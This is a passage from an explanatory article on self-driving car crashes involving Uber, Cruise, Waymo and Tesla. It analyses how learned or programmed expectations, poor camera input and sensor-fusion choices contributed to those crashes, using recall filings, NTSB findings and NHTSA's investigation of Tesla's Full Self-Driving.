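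Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British testing organisation Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a track with a motorised dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

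These findings are consistent with the software having contributed to the crash through its wrong forecast. Uber expected its software to make mistakes and relied on a person to catch them, so a wrong forecast became fatal when that person was looking at a phone.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing midblock. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, let the car brake hard even when that would only soften a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation tested all the software changes together, so it can't show which were necessary. Uber also reported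 no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

### A bus whose front half was out of sight

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise described the error in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a defect filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Such filings are called recalls even when, as here, the fix is a software update that doesn't require a workshop visit.

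The car first saw both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* puts the impact speed at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt.

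Each assumption is reasonable by itself. A vehicle that disappears behind something still exists, and software that stopped tracking it would be dangerous. The rear of a bus also has to follow the front, but this means that if the rear is slowing, the front must be slowing too. The rear section was in plain view directly ahead of the car, so its slowing was evidence against the forecast. Cruise wrote that the car reacted to the predicted actions of the hidden front section instead of the actual actions of the visible rear section.

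A standard way to combine two estimates of the same speed is to weight each by its certainty. If the front section's estimated speed is f with a typical error of σf, and the rear section's measured speed is r with a typical error of σr, then:

combined speed = (f ÷ σf² + r ÷ σr²) ÷ (1 ÷ σf² + 1 ÷ σr²)

A reasonable expectation can cause harm if the software doesn't become less certain of it over time. In an invented example, the front of a bus was moving at 5 metres a second when last seen, and the car now measures the rear at 2 metres a second, with an error of 0.3. If the software still assigns an error of 0.3 to the front's speed, the combined estimate is 3.5 metres a second, which is far too fast. The front's error should be larger, because a bus can lose several metres a second in the two seconds that its front is out of sight. If that error grows to 3, the estimate falls to about 2.03,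 close to the rear's measured speed. Cruise did not disclose how its software weighed the two sections.

Cruise updated its software within two days. It called the error exceptionally rare, saying its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. By Cruise's own account, however, a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the error, so any miles driven before then are not evidence of how often it would occur. Cruise said its extensive simulations also supported its claim that the error was rare, but it published no rate.

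### A pickup towed backwards

Waymo's recall 24E-013, filed in February 2024, concerned another pair of connected vehicles. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo robotaxi struck the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second robotaxi struck the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

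Waymo attributed the collisions to the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the pickup and the tow truck, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. The company did not state the underlying assumption, but it was probably that vehicles travel roughly in the direction they face. This is true of nearly every moving vehicle on a road, but not of a pickup towed tail-first, so every new measurement of the pickup's position differed from the forecast.

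The second collision is more informative because two cars with the same software are likely to make the same guess about such an odd sight, whereas two human drivers might guess differently. A bad prior can therefore cause a series of crashes before anyone notices the first. One software update can also remove that prior from the whole fleet, and Waymo finished updating its vehicles about a month after the collisions.

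### A collision of the wrong kind

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The initial impact may have been hard for any driver to avoid, but the dragging happened because Cruise's collision detection software misclassified the collision. In the recall it filed that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for one on the side of the car. The software was programmed to move the car out of the traffic lane after some collisions. That makes sense after a sideswipe, because a stationary car may cause another crash, but with a person underneath, the car should have stayed still.

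As in Tempe, the software acted on a single label, even though mistaking a frontal collision for a sideswipe could make the car move and kill the pedestrian, while the opposite mistake would only make it block a lane for a while. Cruise changed the software so that the car would remain stationary after a collision like this one.

### Poles, gates and chains

Software can also locate an object correctly but underestimate the harm of hitting it. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph while driving down an alley in Phoenix to pick up a passenger. The pole stood at road level, with no curb around it.

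Waymo's June 2024 recall attributed the collision with the pole to a combination of two conditions. The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", a rating of how much harm a collision would do, and the stored map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. As a result, neither safeguard stopped the car when its planned path ran through the pole. The car was relying on two expectations, a learned or programmed one about the object and a stored one about the road. Waymo corrected both the scoring software and the map.

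Low damage scores are useful because cars constantly meet leaves, plastic bags and overhanging twigs, and a car that avoided touching any of them would often stop unnecessarily. The mistake was to give a wooden pole a low score too.

In May 2025 Waymo filed a further recall, for about 1,200 vehicles, over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The company had recorded 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none with injuries, and had updated its cars before filing. Some of the 16 may have been missed detections rather than misreadings. A chain across a driveway is thin, hangs in the air and reflects few laser points, so a detector may discard it as noise or fail to register it at all. In the pole crash, by contrast, Waymo's reference to a damage score shows that the software had registered the object.

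### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 freeway recalls seem to offer the clearest test of a map prior. The cars may have driven into lanes that workers had closed with cones because their stored maps showed the lanes as open, but the filings do not establish this.

The first recall, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles. It lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, in which cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo wrote that its software was giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

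The "and/or" leaves two faults open. A car may have failed to recognise the closure, which is a misreading of the scene, or it may have recognised the closure and driven in anyway to get away from something else, which means it ranked the dangers wrongly and chose the wrong action. Waymo wrote that the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise the closures, but it repeated the "and/or" for the Bay Area. It left the form's field for the cause blank, both in the original report and in the July amendment that described the fix. Neither version mentions the map.

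There is indirect evidence that stored information played some part. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, and the July remedy included operational changes to identify such zones better and keep cars out of them. This suggests that the cars could have received data on some closures before they set off, but did not. That is consistent with the software expecting open lanes, but also with a car that had no such expectation and failed to read a sign. The rest of the remedy addressed both faults that Waymo had named. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one.

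Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, gave one of the few outside accounts. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble started near a merge where "the lanes were kind of all merging". His description suggests that the layout was ambiguous, but a passenger can't tell what the software detected.

Waymo finished installing the new software on 29 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, with no collisions. California barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Its second recall, in November, covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that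 Waymo was still working on a remedy. The recurrence means that the June software left at least one cause in place, but does not show which.

Waymo's trouble with school buses also shows how hard it can be to tell a misreading from a bad choice of action. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Those cars had evidently reacted to the bus. The same passage mentions features designed to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which hints at a conflict between two rules. NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026, after most of the recorded violations turned out to have happened since Waymo said its remedy was in place.

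### The pattern and its limits

Two expectations account for the best-explained of these crashes. The first is that an object's type determines how it will move. This led the software to predict that the woman in Tempe would travel up the left lane, and it probably caused the wrong forecast for the towed pickup. The second is that an object keeps moving as before once it is out of sight, which led the software to treat the front of the San Francisco bus as still moving as before after the bus had slowed. In both cases, the software was already receiving measurements that contradicted the expectation, but it gave them too little weight or discarded them.

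A car can also make the opposite error and forget a hidden thing too soon. Waymo's other recall in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal reports that the car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the car dropped the officer's instruction when it lost sight of the officer. Making the software forget hidden things faster, to prevent another bus crash, could make this kind of crash more likely. The better remedy is for the software to remember the hidden thing and become steadily less certain of what it is doing.

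The pattern rests on a handful of cases, and the pole and the closed lanes fit it poorly. The evidence is also uneven, because the NTSB had the full log of the Tempe crash and no commercial interest in the findings, while most of the other explanations come from the company whose software failed. Companies can choose how much to explain, as the blank cause field shows. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the October 2023 crash left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

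Crash reports also cover only the occasions when an expectation was wrong. The assumption that vehicles follow their lanes is right thousands of times a day on a single road, and without it a car would brake for traffic that was merely passing. Waymo claims a thirteenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, but that figure describes the whole system and doesn't show how much any one assumption contributes. A company could measure that by replaying its recorded drives in simulation with the assumption weakened, then counting the collisions added and avoided. Neither Cruise nor Waymo included such a count in the bus and closed-lane filings.

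## Crashes in which the cameras had poor input

A camera blinded by the sun can give the planner the same empty list of objects as a camera pointed at an empty road. In the Tempe crash and the San Francisco bus crash, the software already had measurements that contradicted its forecast. In most of the crashes below, such measurements were weak or missing, and the car kept going.

### How a missing detection becomes an empty road

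A planner that receives only a list of detected objects can't tell whether the detector had a clear view of a stretch of road and found nothing, or couldn't see it. Treating both cases as empty road works well in clear air, where a good detector rarely misses a car. In glare, fog or dust, the detector is more likely to miss a car, and the planner then receives the same list as if the car weren't there.

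Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let p be the prior probability that a stopped car is in the lane ahead, and d the chance that the detector would find it. If the detector never raises a false alarm, then:

P(car | no detection) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

On a hypothetical freeway on a foggy morning, p might be 1% because traffic is slow and some drivers have already crashed. If the detector finds 99% of stopped cars, an empty list lowers p to about 0.01%. If fog has cut that rate to 20%, an empty list lowers p only to 0.8%. At a rate of zero, p stays at 1% because the list contains no information. Software that still assumes 99% when the true rate is 20% underestimates the danger by a factor of about 80.

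With the losses used earlier (1,000 for hitting somebody, 1 for a needless stop), a driverless car should brake when the chance of hitting somebody is above about 0.1%. It should drive on in the first case and brake, or at least slow down, in the second. A driver assistance system with an attentive driver has a threshold of about 9%, so it would drive on in both. That is defensible only while the driver can see better than the cameras and knows when to take over.

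Fog removes the evidence gradually. It scatters light, so an object's contrast with its background fades with distance x roughly like this:

contrast at x = contrast close up × exp(−3x ÷ V)

V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. At a visibility of 100 metres, a black car keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres and about 1% at 150. A detector that needs 10% contrast would stop finding black cars beyond about 77 metres and would lose grey ones at shorter distances. Glare can remove contrast more abruptly, because direct sun can push part of the image sensor to its maximum reading, leaving the pixels there equally white whether or not a truck is in front of them.

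An end-to-end model may have no object list, but it can acquire the same default in training. If the drivers in its recordings mostly kept going when the camera image washed out, and mostly did so without crashing, the network learns to keep going too. Engineers can counter this with degradation detection, software that judges whether the sensor input is still good enough. In a driver assistance system, its main purpose is to warn the driver in time.

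### Williston and Mountain View

The NTSB investigated two early fatal crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. Its findings only partly support the common description of these crashes as cases in which the car could not see.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph under a semitrailer that was turning across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB, the car neither warned the driver nor braked because Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. This gap in the design would have existed in any lighting. The popular account, that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky, comes from Tesla's first public statement.

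The investigators also found that the driver should have had at least 10 seconds to see the truck. They named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and said Tesla's design contributed because it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. But the default also played a part in the Williston crash, because the software did not count a trailer seen from the side as an obstacle and treated the space it filled as road.

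On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on US 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The barrier stood in a gore, the paved triangle between a freeway and an exit lane. The NTSB found that limitations in the camera software had led Autopilot to steer into the gore, and worn markings probably contributed. The usual description of the crash, that the car followed lane lines into a barrier, is therefore roughly right.

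The Tesla was accelerating when it hit the barrier, which the usual description omits. It had been following another vehicle at about 62 mph. When the software no longer found a vehicle ahead, it sped up towards the 75 mph that the driver had set. This acceleration is the clearest case of the empty-road default in either crash. Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance system to detect this kind of barrier. The NTSB also found that the driver was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and that Tesla's monitoring of drivers was ineffective.

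Both crashes happened in clear daylight, and both cars had radar as well as cameras. The crashes show what happens when a system cannot represent an obstacle, but they are weak evidence about how systems handle fog or glare.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The better evidence on poor input comes from a federal investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a two-page summary of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved an injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

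On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). By then the case had grown to cover 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death and one other person injured. NHTSA learned of seven of the crashes from reports that companies must file with it, and of the other two from Tesla itself.

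The agency defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from "properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead". Ordinary rain and darkness can fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights deal with them.

The alleged defect also changed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the first set of questions to Tesla, described it as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" poor visibility. By March 2026, the alleged defect was that the degradation detection system failed to detect the problem and warn the driver. The case is therefore now mostly about whether the software detected that its camera input was poor, and less about how it interpreted that input.

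NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the agency's investigation, describes crashes in which FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in which the system missed the poor visibility or warned too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". NHTSA does not say how many there were.

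A late warning is little better than none. If a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car covers 37.5 metres before braking and about 45 metres while braking. The alert has to come at least 3.3 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle, and earlier if the driver is looking elsewhere.

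Fog may have hidden some vehicles so that FSD never detected them, but losing a vehicle it was already tracking is a different failure. In that case, the software had recent evidence of a vehicle that was probably still there, and driving on as if the lane were clear would give that evidence too little weight. Cruise's software made the opposite error in the San Francisco bus crash, when it relied too heavily on its memory of a hidden object. The summary doesn't give the number of crashes for each failure or describe what FSD did in the seconds after losing track of a vehicle.

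The claim that FSD treats undetected space as empty by default is an inference from NHTSA's description of the system and from the crashes, in which the cars failed to respond adequately to vehicles that were there. NHTSA does not state this, and the closest it comes is describing FSD as using cameras to detect and respond to the road ahead, "projecting a path forward" from traffic controls, vehicles, pedestrians and the roadway.

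Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation and opened the second on the same day, faulting the system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adding six recent incidents for study.

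No one can calculate a crash rate from these nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA has asked for miles driven in each mode but not for miles driven in fog or glare, so even a full answer would not settle how the system compares with human drivers. The public can check very little of this. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla redacts the crash narrative and the software version in virtually all of its federal reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives.

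### The questions of July 2026

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), and several are relevant to the empty-road default.

In one request, NHTSA asks for the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers before handing over, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. The answers could show how long each step took in each crash. Slow recognition would point to the degradation detector, while quick recognition followed by a late alert would point to a decision by Tesla's engineers about when to alert the driver.

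Another request is for the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If the detection distance in fog were 40 metres, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared could stop for a stationary vehicle from at most about 20 metres a second (46 mph). If the driver has to brake and needs 1.5 seconds to react, the limit drops to about 15 metres a second (34 mph). Investigators could compare such limits with the speeds in the crash logs to see whether FSD was driving too fast to stop within its detection distance.

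NHTSA also asked how Tesla tuned the degradation detector, including how many training examples had fog, glare or dust, at what threshold the detector reports a problem, and how many problems it missed or falsely reported. This implies that the detector is a trained classifier with its own prior. If nearly all its training images were clear, it would report a bad view only on strong evidence.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for technical details and test results for "direct photon count", a camera update that Tesla presented to investors in 2025 as a way to deal with glare. It has also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that the document almost certainly contains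 Tesla's own analysis of hazards that radar catches and cameras miss, though it acknowledges that the contents are unknown. The title does suggest such an analysis, but it would equally suit a study of thousands of drives or one engineer's plea about a single incident, and these would differ greatly as evidence in the dispute over Tesla's removal of radar.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. As of early December 2026, neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the answers, and the investigation does not appear to have led to a recall.

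Little can be inferred about the contents of Tesla's replies from their confidentiality. Tesla requested permanent confidentiality when it answered the first round of questions, arguing in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that competitors could use the information to improve their own technology. A later reply is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

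### Tesla's side

Tesla's main defence is that FSD requires a supervising driver. The company states this in a footnote on its website and instructs drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. In all nine crashes, somebody was in a position to brake, and a person can see fog closing in without an alert from the car.

The argument has merit, but it assumes that the driver can judge what the cameras see. With the visor down, a driver facing a low sun can see tolerably well while the forward camera sees almost nothing. He also has reason to wait, because if FSD has braked for the last several hundred vehicles ahead of him, he expects it to brake for the next one. By the time he notices that it hasn't, he has used up much of the distance he needed to stop.

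Tesla has encouraged that expectation. The July letter lists 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk, the company's chief executive, was replying to a video that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had already written to Tesla in 2025 about the risk that drivers would rely on the system too much. In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore alerts that sound too often, and NHTSA has asked for the evidence.

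The company has also said that direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. This change is separate from the update that might have affected three of the nine crashes. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, in which very bright and very dark areas lose detail. Using the raw readings could plausibly recover the outline of a truck near the sun, but not where the pixels have already reached their maximum.

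Fog is harder because it removes contrast before the light reaches the camera. By the fading formula above, at a visibility of 100 metres, a detector that needed half as much contrast would see only about 23 metres further. When the first stage closed, NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated system or when they had received it.

A more sensitive system would also brake for more things that aren't there. NHTSA sent Tesla a letter asking what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused FSD to miss more real hazards. The same day, the agency closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). If needless braking did little harm, accepting more missed vehicles to reduce it would have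 been a poor trade. Tesla's answers should show whether it made that trade.

### Blindness or a wrong expectation

When camera input is poor, it is hard to tell whether a crash came from the missing input or from a wrong expectation, because the car still has to travel at some speed and the system's expectations set that speed. It is more useful to ask whether the images still contained evidence of the vehicle ahead, which better software could have found. If they contained none, no interpretation of them would have helped, and the remaining faults are the car's speed, the late warning and the choice of sensors.

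Investigators could start with the raw recordings. If people who didn't know the outcome, or another detector, could find the vehicle in the same frames at a distance that left room to stop, then the camera recorded enough to detect it in time. The system could still have missed the vehicle because its detector is bad at faint shapes, or because its network gives them too little weight when its prior favors an open road.

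Replaying the footage with only the setting changed would help separate those explanations. Engineers could place the same faint car, at the same size and contrast, on an open freeway and at the end of a queue at traffic lights, where stopped cars are common. If the network detected the car only at the lights, its prior would explain the miss on the freeway, since the evidence would be about the same in both scenes. If it missed the car in both, the more likely cause would be a weak detector or too little contrast.

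Another test would replace the last few seconds of a crash recording with blank frames. If FSD's planned speed hardly changed, the real images had contributed little to the plan, and the car was relying on its priors. If FSD slowed for the blank frames but not for the foggy ones, it had probably treated the foggy images as clear enough to drive on, and the fault would lie in how it assesses visibility.

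The crashes in which FSD lost a vehicle it had been tracking could settle the question most directly. The logs should show how long the software kept accounting for the vehicle after last detecting it, and whether the planned speed rose, held or fell. A rise, as in Mountain View, would show that the system treated the lost detection as evidence that the lane had cleared.

NHTSA has asked for part of this material, including video of each crash and renderings of the path FSD had planned. In its letter, NHTSA did not ask Tesla to replay the crashes with altered images. An outsider would need the raw recordings and the software version each car was running to do this, and Tesla treats the version as confidential.

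## The case for committing to one learned interpretation

Tesla began removing radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Elon Musk reportedly overruled engineers who tried to persuade him to keep it (Electrek, 2025), and he has since defended the decision as a way to reduce ambiguity. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, defends the company's use of a single network to turn video into steering and braking.

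Musk's and Elluswamy's arguments deal with ambiguity in opposite ways, and a company can accept either without the other, though people often treat them as one position. Musk wants to remove a source of conflicting readings, while Elluswamy wants to stop software from resolving conflicting readings too early.

### Sensor contention

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said solid-state lidar costs $500 and asked why carmakers would leave it out. He favored combining cameras, radar and lidar, but said he could be proven wrong. In an X post quoted by Teslarati, Elon Musk replied that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention". He asked "which one wins?" if their readings conflict with the cameras'. He also said Tesla's cars became safer once the company relied on cameras, but gave no figures.

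If the software always follows the radar over the camera, the car brakes for bridges and overhead signs. If it always follows the camera, the radar never changes what the car does. A useful rule has to let the radar override the camera some of the time, and engineers have to work out when.

Bayes' rule gives an answer if they know how reliable each sensor is. In an invented example, one stretch of road in 10,000 has a stopped car on it. The radar reports 90% of stopped cars, but it also reports one on 1% of empty stretches. Now the radar reports a car and the camera reports nothing. In clear air the camera misses 5% of stopped cars, so if the two sensors' errors are independent:

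P(car) = 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.05%

That is below the 0.1% braking threshold used earlier for a driverless car, so in clear air the car should drive on. If a low sun raises the camera's miss rate to 80%, the probability rises to about 0.7% and the car should brake. Software that still uses the clear-air miss rate in glare will follow the camera when it should follow the radar.

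An ideal decision-maker is never worse off with another measurement, because it can always ignore it. Musk's argument is therefore a practical one, that developers may misjudge the reliability of their sensors so badly that an extra sensor does more harm than good. That could well have been true of Tesla's radar and software in 2021 without being true of better radar or of lidar. Removing the radar also doesn't help in cases where the radar would have been right. In the glare example, the blinded camera alone leaves a probability of 0.008%, and the car keeps driving.

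### Keeping doubt until the last decision

In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer vision conference, Elluswamy (2025) described the interface between perception and planning as "very ill-defined". He said it can lose critical information because it is hard to carry uncertainty through every stage of a modular system. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) called such interfaces "leaky abstractions".

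Suppose two boxy shapes ahead could be a truck pulling a trailer or two cars driving close together. If the interface to the planner is a plain list of objects, the planner gets only one version. Attaching a probability to each object helps only partly, because the list still doesn't record that what one shape is depends on what the other is. A 50% chance that the front shape is a truck and a 50% chance that the rear one is a trailer also allow for a trailer following an unconnected car. Keeping every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 objects with four possible types each have about a trillion combinations. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the earlier one, Elluswamy (2026) said engineers could technically put probability distributions on these interfaces, but he didn't think it worked very well in practice.

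An end-to-end network has no such list. Its layers pass on large sets of numbers whose meaning no engineer has fixed. When the planned path is wrong during training, the correction runs back through the whole network. Elluswamy wrote on X, in a post reproduced by the blogger qwagrox, that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". If recorded drivers slowed slightly when a shape had a 17% chance of being a pedestrian and didn't slow at 2%, training pushes the network to represent that difference. The network can then slow down without first deciding whether the shape is a pedestrian.

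The argument is that the network can preserve ambiguity until it issues a command. Tesla's network issues 36 commands a second, so a car moving at 30 metres a second travels less than a metre before the network can revise its choice. The single network also takes a predictable time to compute each command. Elluswamy contrasts this with modular software, whose processing time can vary.

However, a network that can preserve uncertainty doesn't necessarily do so, because training discards any distinction that doesn't improve the result, including uncertainty that the recorded drivers ignored. An object list also loses information, but engineers can read what is left. Engineers can also train separate components together and pass richer information than a list between them, as Waymo does with cameras, lidar and radar. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that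 Waymo tried the undivided networks that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favor and judged their safety assurances insufficient.

### What learned priors add

Uber's software in Tempe could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock because that goal was not on its list. A network trained on enough midblock crossings does not depend on such a list. Elluswamy's favorite examples are also behaviors that would be hard to write rules for. In one clip, a Tesla waits until the last of several chickens has crossed the road, which he said would take a "chicken leg detector" to handle with rules. In another, it reverses and drives around some geese that are standing still.

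Elluswamy's most impressive example is a car ahead that spins, hits a barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla began braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car reached the barrier, while it was still moving away. Software that extended the car's current motion would have predicted no conflict. Elluswamy credits the size of Tesla's fleet, which he says could supply 500 years of driving a day. The company picks out rare events from that driving for training.

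Tesla chose these clips, so they show that the network can do such things but not how often it does. In the June talk, Elluswamy also showed a drive in dense fog with the words "No problem." Three months earlier, NHTSA had moved its investigation of FSD's crashes in glare, fog and dust to an engineering analysis.

*PriorEye*, from researchers at Oxford, measured how much one kind of prior helps driving networks. The team gave the networks stored street-level pictures of the next 100 metres of their route, taken every 5 metres, and laid images of dirt and frost over the live camera pictures. Heavy mud cut one network's driving score from 44.9 to 21.0 without the stored pictures, and from 48.6 to 32.8 with them. The stored pictures reduced the loss but, as in the test without live perception described earlier, could not replace the cameras.

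A strong prior does less damage if the network can discount it. When the researchers supplied a wrong prior, using pictures from about 500 metres away, the network shifted nearly all its attention to a fallback, a set of learned values that doesn't depend on location, and its score fell only to 45.3. A version without the fallback dropped to 38.5.

With the pictures, the network's overall score rose, but its scores for avoiding collisions fell slightly. On one collision measure, it did worse than the original network in seven of 450 scenes and better in three. Those are too few scenes to rule out chance, but the team's explanation is plausible. The pictures show the road but not the current traffic, and the network drove more confidently with them, which sometimes reduced its margin from other road users.

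### Merging conflicting reports into one record

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) answer Musk's question differently in *Information Coordination as a Bridge*. They keep all the sensors and settle disagreements before a language model reasons about the scene. Four programs detect objects, one each from camera, lidar and radar data and one from camera and lidar combined. The software matches detections that seem to be of the same object and combines them by weighted vote. Each program's weight depends on how well its type of sensor measures the property in question, how reliable the program has been, and its current confidence.

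Merging reduced the share of duplicate reports in the combined list from 25% to 0.7%. The system resolved 91.7% of conflicts between sensors correctly, while the language-model pipelines that the team rebuilt for comparison resolved less than 5%. Merging also improved the language models' answers to questions about driving scenes. Qwen-14B, for example, went from 50% to 75% correct. Some of that gain may come from the input shrinking from about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) to 260.

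The paper also argues against hedging, based on a single example. Near some roadworks, the camera identified the vehicle ahead as a van and the lidar identified it as an SUV. A comparison model given both labels did not name the type. Liu and colleagues write that such hedged answers are less useful for later decisions. But that model still recommended slowing down and being ready to stop, almost exactly as their own system did. Hedging did no harm here, because a driver brakes the same way for a van and an SUV.

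The system also preserves uncertainty by flagging uncertain properties and keeping conflicting reports attached to the merged record. It kept a pedestrian whom the radar had missed. The results are good evidence for removing duplicates and contradictions before the data reaches a planner, but they don't show that a planner performs better without information about the software's uncertainty.

### Shortcuts inside driving networks

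The main objection to relying on a learned interpretation is that the network may have learned something other than what its developers think. Elluswamy acknowledges this problem in his own network. It has to reduce roughly two billion input tokens to two outputs, steering and acceleration, and can easily learn a false connection, such as one between moving tree branches and braking.

Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon found a shortcut of this kind in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019). They tested four published networks that estimate distance from a single image. In some tests, they pasted cars into road scenes and changed the cars' size and position separately. A more distant car looks smaller and sits higher in the image, closer to the horizon. The networks ignored size and relied on vertical position.

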